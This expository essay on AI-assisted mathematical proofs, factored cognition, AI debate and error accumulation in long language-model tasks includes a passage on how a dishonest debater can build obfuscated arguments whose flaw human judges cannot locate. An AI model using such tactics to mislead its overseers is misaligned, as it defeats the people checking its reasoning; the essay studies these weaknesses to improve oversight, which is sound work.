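The day after OpenAI's release, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's model had now proved it, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz spent the evening with the manuscript and told Aaronson that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Much of it made no sense to her, and it mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance. This was her first impression after a few hours, but hardly anyone was better prepared to read the proof.

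A proof announced in early November was easier to follow. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose output is between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is, roughly, how much the output changes when that input flips. They conjectured that if the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a fairly large influence, however many inputs there are. The average of a million inputs is consistent with this, because each input has almost no influence but the average itself hardly varies.

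They had already shown that the conjecture would limit the advantage of quantum computers. The chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of this kind, whose degree is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its data. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining input until the polynomial is nearly constant and the answer is clear. If the conjecture is true, this takes few enough readings that a quantum computer has no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

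The startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Claude model, proved that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d^6, where d is the polynomial's degree. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of these experts had already written an exposition. They had therefore understood the proof within a few weeks, although specialists had spent years on the conjecture and an attempted proof in 2019 had failed.

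Later in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it closely, at one line a minute for eight hours a day, would take almost a century, so mathematicians ran it through con-leche instead.

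On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different. This means that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations, with an exponent of (log n)^(4/3) in Anthropic's and (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's. The difference suggests that the arguments were not identical. Like Ferguson's and Wrench's calculations of pi, the proofs support each other to the extent that they do not share steps.

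Once a stronger system has written out a proof in full, slower minds can confirm it whether or not they understand it. Understanding depends more on how the proof is built and explained. The experts who mastered the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had a precise question, years of related work and a finished argument to study, so they did not have to decide which approach to pursue.

Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture themselves with some more years of work, in which case the AI's advantage here was mainly speed. No one can test this fairly now, because anyone who tries will already know that the conjecture is true.

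## Dividing hard reasoning among people with little time, 2016 to 2026

The experts who worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had years of training and weeks to study it. Some AI researchers have asked whether people could do hard thinking in much smaller pieces, with each person spending at most a few minutes and seeing only a fragment of the problem. If so, many slow minds might together find new results as well as check finished ones. Blanch's worksheets divided work in this way, but she already knew which calculation to do. In the attempts described here, the people doing the work also have to decide how to divide it.

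### A person who can consult copies of himself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in its purest form in 2016. Pace quotes his definition in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions as Hugh himself would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore pass part of a question to a copy of himself, who can pass parts of that to further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

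If Hugh had to decide whether a bridge was safe, he might ask one copy for the heaviest likely load and another for the strength of the weakest beam. If every copy in turn asks ten others and this tree of questions goes six levels down, more than a million copies contribute, though none works for long. Since nobody can copy Hugh, Christiano hoped to approximate the tree with AI systems trained to imitate people. The method would work only if people can break hard questions into parts that make sense on their own, an assumption known as the factored cognition hypothesis.

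Errors build up in such a tree as they do in any long chain of steps. If each copy fails 1 per cent of the time, an answer that depends on ten copies fails about 10 per cent of the time.

### Voting when there are many good answers

In October 2016 Christiano asked how a group could fail less often than its members, a problem he called reliability amplification. He proposed taking three copies of an agent, letting them talk, and having each suggest an action. Each copy then approves any number of the suggestions, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. Because Christiano had AI systems in mind, he assumed that a member that fails might be trying to mislead the others.

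If each of the three members fails 1 per cent of the time, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10,000, and the group then fails too. Exactly one member fails about 3 per cent of the time. If the other two can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, the group chooses the bad one a third of the time and is no more reliable than one person. If they recognise bad suggestions well enough that the group chooses the bad one only a tenth of the time, the group fails about 0.3 per cent of the time.

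Von Neumann's gates could correct a signal by majority vote, without recognising which copies were correct, because all the correct copies were the same. But a hard question may have many good answers. Christiano gave the example of a person who picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If people with different good answers can't agree on one, voting never gets the failure rate below 1 per cent.

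Long tasks add another difficulty. If three mathematicians each plan a proof and vote for one person's opening step, the other two may not know how to continue from it. The group therefore needs a shared plan that any member could continue, like the note that Turing's human computer leaves for the next sitting. Discussion also takes time away from thinking. The members must be about equally able, because a much cleverer member who has failed could win votes for mistakes too subtle for the others to notice.

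Christiano hoped to alternate dividing tasks, which makes a group more capable but less reliable, with voting, which makes it more reliable but less capable. Suppose that division multiplies the failure rate by ten and is followed by a perfect majority vote of three. An initial failure rate of 0.1 per cent rises to 1 per cent, then falls to 0.03 per cent. But an initial rate of 1 per cent rises to 10 per cent and falls only to 2.8 per cent, leaving the group less reliable than when it began. The two effects balance at an initial rate of about 1 in 300, a threshold similar to von Neumann's.

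All this assumes that failures are random. Voting among Hugh's copies does not help when a question misleads most of them, and Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical problems in relay. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They ran it with Ought, a research group that studied factored cognition. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem and, after ten minutes, passed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

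The players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. That is 12 hours per solution, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is unfair to the relay because the work was spread over so many problems. Each got about seven turns on average, and only 25 got more than five. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient". Goldhaber later wrote that he didn't think there was "much to conclude" about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have been at fault.

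The individual failures are more informative. The longest chain had 41 players, counting numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. One line of their program failed to record a number's first digit as present, so the program would presumably have missed 9876543210, whose only 9 is at the front. The line was still there when the last player finished, a copied error like the ones that table-makers took over from Vlacq. The website would have rejected a wrong answer, so players could learn that something was wrong, but ten minutes was too short to find the error.

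One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had set out a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. If each turn adds notes that take a minute to read and nobody condenses them, the eleventh player has no time left to work, and adding more players doesn't help. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes, or crossed out and labelled passages so others could skip them.

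### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that claim or subclaim was to be true. The group accepted an argument only if every step passed.

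Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges for each step. The table gives the results under the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 per cent of acceptances correct. (The first two rows include two extra arguments.)

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
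| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Under a more ordinary setting, the two-level arguments led to 28 correct verdicts out of 49, with 9 false acceptances and 12 false rejections. Deciding all 49 by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in five. Ought called the study exploratory and the method brittle, and found no clear difference between one level and two.

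When every step must pass, dividing an argument further gives judges more chances to reject a sound argument. The two-level arguments had about four steps each. If judges accept a sound step 90 per cent of the time, they accept a sound four-step argument only 66 per cent of the time, so the smaller steps have to be much easier to judge for the division to help.

The best setting for two-level arguments rejected a step if the most sceptical judge, or nearly the most sceptical, gave it less than a 23 per cent chance, even if most judges accepted it. This probably helped because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50 per cent even for false claims.

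One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to them as "kids" and "brats". The review made clear elsewhere that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this. In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film was political. Judges overlooked the gap between these subclaims and the main claim, which was that he was glad the film's political message was spreading. He actually cared about its artistic treatment of history. Missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances, as did overly complicated steps. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve false rejections.

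Taken together, the two experiments suggest where voting would help.

| Failure | Would voting repair it? |
|---|---|
| A slip in one line of code | Yes, if several people write the line separately before anyone builds on it |
| Judges who read the same step differently | Partly, since it evens out random disagreement but leaves a shared tendency to believe |
| Context missing from the page | No, because every voter lacks it |
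| A badly divided problem | No, unless people also compare different ways of dividing it |
| Notes too long to read in one turn | No |

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A long argument can also mislead judges who correctly assess every step they see. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), encountered this problem while studying debate, a proposal in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. They used human debaters and physics questions. One debater breaks an answer into subclaims, the debaters choose one to break down further, and the process repeats until they reach a point small enough for the judge to decide. The judge follows only one path through the argument and relies on the honest debater to steer towards the flaw.

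But the honest debater may know that there is a flaw without knowing where. For example, a dishonest debater could argue that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, which together would make it prime. If 91 were prime, then by the theorem that Wrench used to check his powers of 2, dividing 2^91 by 91 would leave a remainder of 2. The remainder is 37, so one of the two subclaims must be false, but this calculation does not reveal the factors of 91 and so does not show which one.

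Finding the 7 takes only a moment. But the same argument works for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, whose factors nobody has found. Whenever the honest debater objects, the dishonest one can split the range again, and the honest one can't tell which half contains the factor. A judge who picks a half at random each time will almost certainly end at a true statement.

Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust this particular argument, so they also gave a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The person arguing for F picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. Splitting each in a similar way gives four claims, still with only one false, and after twenty rounds there are about a million. Someone who checks a thousand of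 them at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the flaw, and an honest argument of the same length has no flaw. Having more judges vote on each claim would not help, because they would be right about nearly every claim they saw.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question in the study. They gave examples rather than success rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest arguments were fragile too. One had about thirty subclaims and another had more than twenty when less than half of each had been written out. In the first, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a subclaim to side with the honest debater. A conclusion that depends on thirty independent steps is 74 per cent certain if each step is 99 per cent certain, and 29 per cent certain if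 each is 96 per cent certain.

A proof checker avoids the problem by testing every line, but someone must first write the whole argument in a formal language. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts often have good reasons for confidence that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check, such as a sense of which approach will work, gained from long experience. A stronger mind might know a great deal in this way. HCH has a similar weakness, because Hugh may divide a question into parts that none of his copies can answer.

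### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover divides the claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until a person can judge the last subclaim directly. The prover is rewarded for correctly identifying the direction of an error and penalized for getting it wrong.

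Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One range does, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range and says this estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. An honest prover who knows the answers can profit from the estimator's errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep her average gain from such guesses close to zero.

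However, true claims win only if the argument is stable, meaning that when each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies must be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because each subclaim could be wrong a tenth of the time, on different occasions, making the conclusion always wrong.

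The number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds of ten subclaims each, training takes about 1,000 debates when ρ = 4 and 100,000 when ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the method is no better than picking paths at random.

Barnes replied in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the new rules do not solve the original examples, and that proofs that need every step to be correct are "out". Brown-Cohen and colleagues also name mathematical proofs as a likely exception and suggest checking them in Lean. Their main theorem was wrong in an early version because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

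Brown-Cohen and Irving use a version of von Neumann's majority vote to show that stable arguments do exist when enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. The three matching calculations for chi Cephei also looked independent. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train AI systems under these rules. The training did not produce truthful reasoning, but it used a very small language model.

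The rules also require the estimator to know what the prover knows. Irving wrote in the same discussion that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Slow people therefore could not act as the estimator against a stronger mind. They would need a second mind about as strong to fill that role, and would judge only the last small claim themselves. A bias they all share could still mislead them in that judgment.

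## Language models over thousands to millions of steps, 2023 to 2026

Ought's relay took 48 hours of volunteers' time to produce fewer than 300 turns, too few to show how errors build up over a very long job. Language models can provide much longer records. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. It makes mistakes on steps it usually gets right. Researchers can give it the same step a thousand times, alter its record of earlier steps, and count every error. They can also start each step afresh, so that the model has only the written page to work from, like Turing's human computer returning to the note he left himself.

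Models may make mistakes in different places than people do. A hundred answers from one model are also more like one clerk repeating a sum a hundred times than a hundred clerks each doing it once. But the arithmetic of error rates, checks and votes is the same for models and people.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University that models which write one token after another are "doomed". If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens has probability (1 − e)^n of being correct. The same formula applies to a human computer who never corrects errors. With one error in 100 tokens, an answer of 69 tokens, or a few sentences, has an even chance of being correct.

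In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) reports that he predicted a very short shelf life for autoregressive models. In his 2024 slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors was a strong assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling the models doomed in September 2025.

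*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a fuller version of the argument by a commenter called Razied. A model learns from text that people wrote, but as it writes, it has to continue from more and more of its own text. In a chess commentary, it may write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books seldom contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover from it and continues as if the queen were gone. One participant in the discussion posted a game in which GPT-4 made 24 legal moves against a chess program and then suggested three illegal ones, including one with a rook it no longer had.

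One reply, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the writer Gwern, was that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer it has already written down. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

This reply shows that e is ambiguous. If an answer that contains a mistake and its correction still counts as correct, then a wrong token that the model later corrects never took the answer outside the set of correct answers. In that case, e in LeCun's formula must be the chance of an error that the model will never repair. That chance may be far lower than the rate at which models write wrong tokens, and it may vary within an answer.

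Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but proposes testing the argument against a model of errors that allows recovery. Suppose a system goes off course at one step in 100 and, once off course, has a 20 per cent chance of getting back at each step. The chance that it is on course falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or 95 per cent, and stays there however long the work continues. In a computation where each result depends on the one before, getting back on course usually means returning to the last correct line, which requires a check.

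Arbuzov and colleagues argue instead that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If one token in 100 is wrong and every token matters, a text of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000 of being correct. If only 90 of them matter, the chance is 40 per cent. If the share stays at 9 per cent, the chance still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, but more slowly. At 10,000 tokens, 900 would matter, and the chance would be about 1 in 8,500. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume rather than measure. Their argument is also of little use for calculation by hand, where nearly every figure matters.

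In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) defends a version of LeCun's conclusion for a single uninterrupted, unchecked chain of reasoning. The proof assumes that each step preserves at most a fixed fraction of the difference between a chain heading for the right conclusion and one heading for the wrong one. Exponential decay of that difference follows almost directly from this assumption, as it did for von Neumann's uncorrected signal. Liao proposes dividing the chain into short segments and consolidating the results between them.

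LeCun's argument has failed as a prediction about what language models could do. An Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long. Lean rejects a faulty line, and the model can then write another. If errors could not be repaired, and each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing one, the proof would have had about a 1 in 440,000 chance of being correct.

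### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If *chair* stands for 42 and *stone* for −17, a model that receives those two words should answer 42 and then 25. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

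All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result, but the first turn was nearly perfect, so the error rate was rising as the task went on.

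The models' accuracy likely fell either because the text in front of them was getting longer or because their earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

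Both causes were real. When the record had no errors, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest, with over 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. When the record had more wrong totals, all of these models, including the largest, made more new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a page full of errors is likely to continue with another.

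Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all the earlier totals were right or all were wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the record did not include their reasoning from previous turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

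Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single answer. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers at once. The table gives the largest number of steps that four reasoning models completed in one answer with at least 80 per cent success. The results are from 2025, and all four models are now old. The last column gives the constant per-step error rate that would produce each result.

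| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's error rate is close to that of Shanks, who got one digit in 10,000 wrong in his extension of pi, and each of the model's steps involved more work than one of his digits. The comparison slightly favors the model, because it received all the numbers at once and could add them in any order or in groups, whereas Shanks had to do his long divisions digit by digit.

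### Twenty disks and a million moves

Two months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a computation about 500 times as long as GPT-5's, done with a smaller and cheaper model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move four disks, the player moves the top three out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the three back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

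In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and almost always failed with more. They had tried to write out the whole solution in one answer. Meyerson and colleagues instead called the model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for every move. Each prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position of the disks and this strategy:

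- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model answered with a move and the new position. The next prompt included both, but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so self-conditioning could not occur. A person could follow the same instructions and, at ten seconds a move and eight hours a day, would need 364 working days to go through the puzzle once.

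GPT-4.1-mini got about one move in 1,000 wrong, so a single pass through the puzzle would have contained about a thousand errors. Meyerson and colleagues therefore took a vote on every move, asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to work out if there is only one wrong answer to compete with it. Let q be the chance that a single vote is right, which is 1 − p, where p is the per-step error rate. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, then change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is that of the original multiplied by ((1 − q)/q)^k. The same is true of every such sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

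1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k).

If q is 0.99, for example, (1 − q)/q is 1/99. With k = 3, the wrong answer wins once in 99^3 + 1 votes, or about one vote in 970,000. A solution of over a million moves would then have a 34 per cent chance of containing no error, compared with 99 per cent for k = 4.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong votes if p is 1 in 100 | No error in 1,048,575 moves | Wrong votes if p is 1 in 1,000 | No error in 1,048,575 moves |
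|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 1 in a trillion | practically certain |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three answers (k = 3). At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes an average of 3.006 answers per move. The rule is wrong about once in a billion moves, compared with about three times in a million for a fixed vote of three, because more answers are collected whenever the first three disagree. The lead required grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so thirty disks, which take about a thousand times as many moves as twenty, would need a lead of four.

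Voting has to happen after every small step for this to work. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on a model's whole answers barely increased the number of steps the model could complete. If each answer had to cover 1,000 moves at this error rate, only 37 per cent of answers would be entirely right, and two wrong answers would seldom match.

### Discarding suspicious answers

The calculation also assumes that two answers to the same prompt go wrong independently. In a trial, GPT-4.1-mini answered 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got no move wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence because, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would have contained only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of errors were common to both runs on average, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no shared errors.

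In the full puzzle, some errors were shared between votes. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted every answer they could interpret, both votes were wrong considerably more often.

Many of these errors came in answers that looked wrong in other ways. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. In one of them, the model tried to move the second-smallest disk while the smallest was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. The researchers discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Removing the long answers did not change the average error rate much because there were so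 few, but discarding both kinds noticeably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The program that discarded answers also checked that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once in the new position, so it would reject an answer that had lost a disk, much as Smith and Wrench's remainders would expose a lost digit.

With these precautions, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of success if the vote had let through more than about one error per 350,000 moves. Nearly all the moves needed only a few votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. On that move, the model often read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom of a peg for the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. In these wrong answers, it wrote disk 13 sometimes at one end of the list and sometimes at the other. Only identical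 answers were counted together, so the wrong votes were split, which helped the right answer win.

The experiment tested only execution, because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model decided how to divide the problem. This version multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers correctly 95 per cent of the time, but they call this work preliminary.

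Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2 per cent of the time. Extra votes then make the result worse, as they did with von Neumann's bundles of wires when most of the copies were wrong. Meyerson and colleagues encountered no move where a wrong answer was more likely among more than a million, but a single one would probably have ruined the run.

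### Errors that increase with length

The formula for voting uses the same error rate for every step. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured errors within single long answers from five models on three kinds of repetitive task: replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. In all 19 combinations of model and task they analysed, the results ruled out a constant, independent error rate per step.

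Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. One formula that fits the results is

exp(−bNa^(N−1)),

where N is the length of the task, b is the error rate for very short tasks, and a is the factor by which each additional step raises the error rate. The fitted values of a were between 1.003 and 1.10. The table shows what happens if b is 0.001 and a is 1.02, and compares it with a constant error rate that gives the same result at 100 steps.

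| Steps | Chance of no error, rising rate | Chance of no error, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 70% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% |
| 150 | 6% | 34% |

The length at which models had an even chance of success ranged from 7 to 344 steps. Hou and colleagues usually put ten problems in each prompt, so the full answers were longer. Several other formulas fit about as well, and the cause of the drop is still unknown.

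This result is consistent with the million correct moves, because it concerns steps within one answer, and each of GPT-4.1-mini's answers covered only one move. As the number of disks increased, its error rate per move also stayed about the same. Hou and colleagues also found that dividing the work helps. Splitting the strings of quantum symbols in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro had an even chance of success from about 80 to 136, and splitting them in three raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the partial results. With three pieces, it combined correct partial results correctly only 76 per cent of the time.

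### Where one step at a time fails

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the method Meyerson and colleagues used for a million moves fails on a puzzle of fewer than 200. In this puzzle, Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers faces an equal number of blue ones across an empty cell, and the player must swap the two colours. With n checkers on each side, this takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. The prompt again contained a complete strategy. The table gives the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini over 50 attempts.

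| Checkers on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. If a model errs 60 per cent of the time on one move in 195 and never on the others, its average error rate is only 0.3 per cent, but the vote on that move will usually be wrong.

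The hard moves mostly involved copying. After choosing the right move, o4-mini had to write out the new row, which might contain a long block of red checkers. When another red checker joined the block, the model often wrote one too few. GPT-5.2 tended to write one blue checker too many. Turing's long rows of 9s are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but have not tested, numbering the checkers, since models copy the numbered disks in the Towers of Hanoi much more reliably.

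LEAD, the paper's own method, first samples the model's next move several times. If the answers all agree, LEAD accepts that move. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

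This works because a move that is hard at the start of a sequence can be easier in the middle of one. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50 per cent of the time when it started there, 74 per cent when it started one move earlier, and 100 per cent when it started two moves earlier. When Pushkin and Abbé used only sequences from the current position, instead of combining sequences from different starting points, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76 per cent to zero.

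Earlier work in the prompt can therefore help as well as harm. Wrong totals led the models that Sinha and colleagues tested into further errors, while correct moves helped GPT-5.2 continue correctly. A human computer might do best if he can see the last few lines of his work and somebody has already checked them.

LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting for 13 checkers. It can also accept a wrong move at the start if all the first answers agree on it. With 17 checkers on each side, this happened so often with GPT-5.2 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70.

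A check that takes much less work would catch the most common mistake. A row with 13 checkers on each side and one gap has 27 cells, so an answer with 26 must be wrong, however many votes it gets. Pushkin and Abbé wanted to measure what models can do without outside help and did not use such a check. But a person with a pencil could count the cells, just as the Towers of Hanoi program counted the disks. Like Blanch's differencing, this check requires someone who knows the problem well enough to see what should stay the same.

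The hard moves also differed from model to model, so having several models vote might remove some of the common errors, as it did with AI-written programs.

### Longer tasks and repeated tries

The evaluator METR measures reliability on long tasks by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, so a time horizon is a half-success length in hours instead of steps. Models can correct mistakes during a task, so the measure depends on the errors they leave uncorrected. Sinha and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, time horizons on software tasks were doubling about every seven months.

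If errors were independent and uncorrected, halving a model's error rate per step would double its half-success length, the number of steps it has a 50 per cent chance of completing without error. A model that improved from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 per cent accuracy per step would gain less each time on an ordinary test, but its half-success length would rise from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277.

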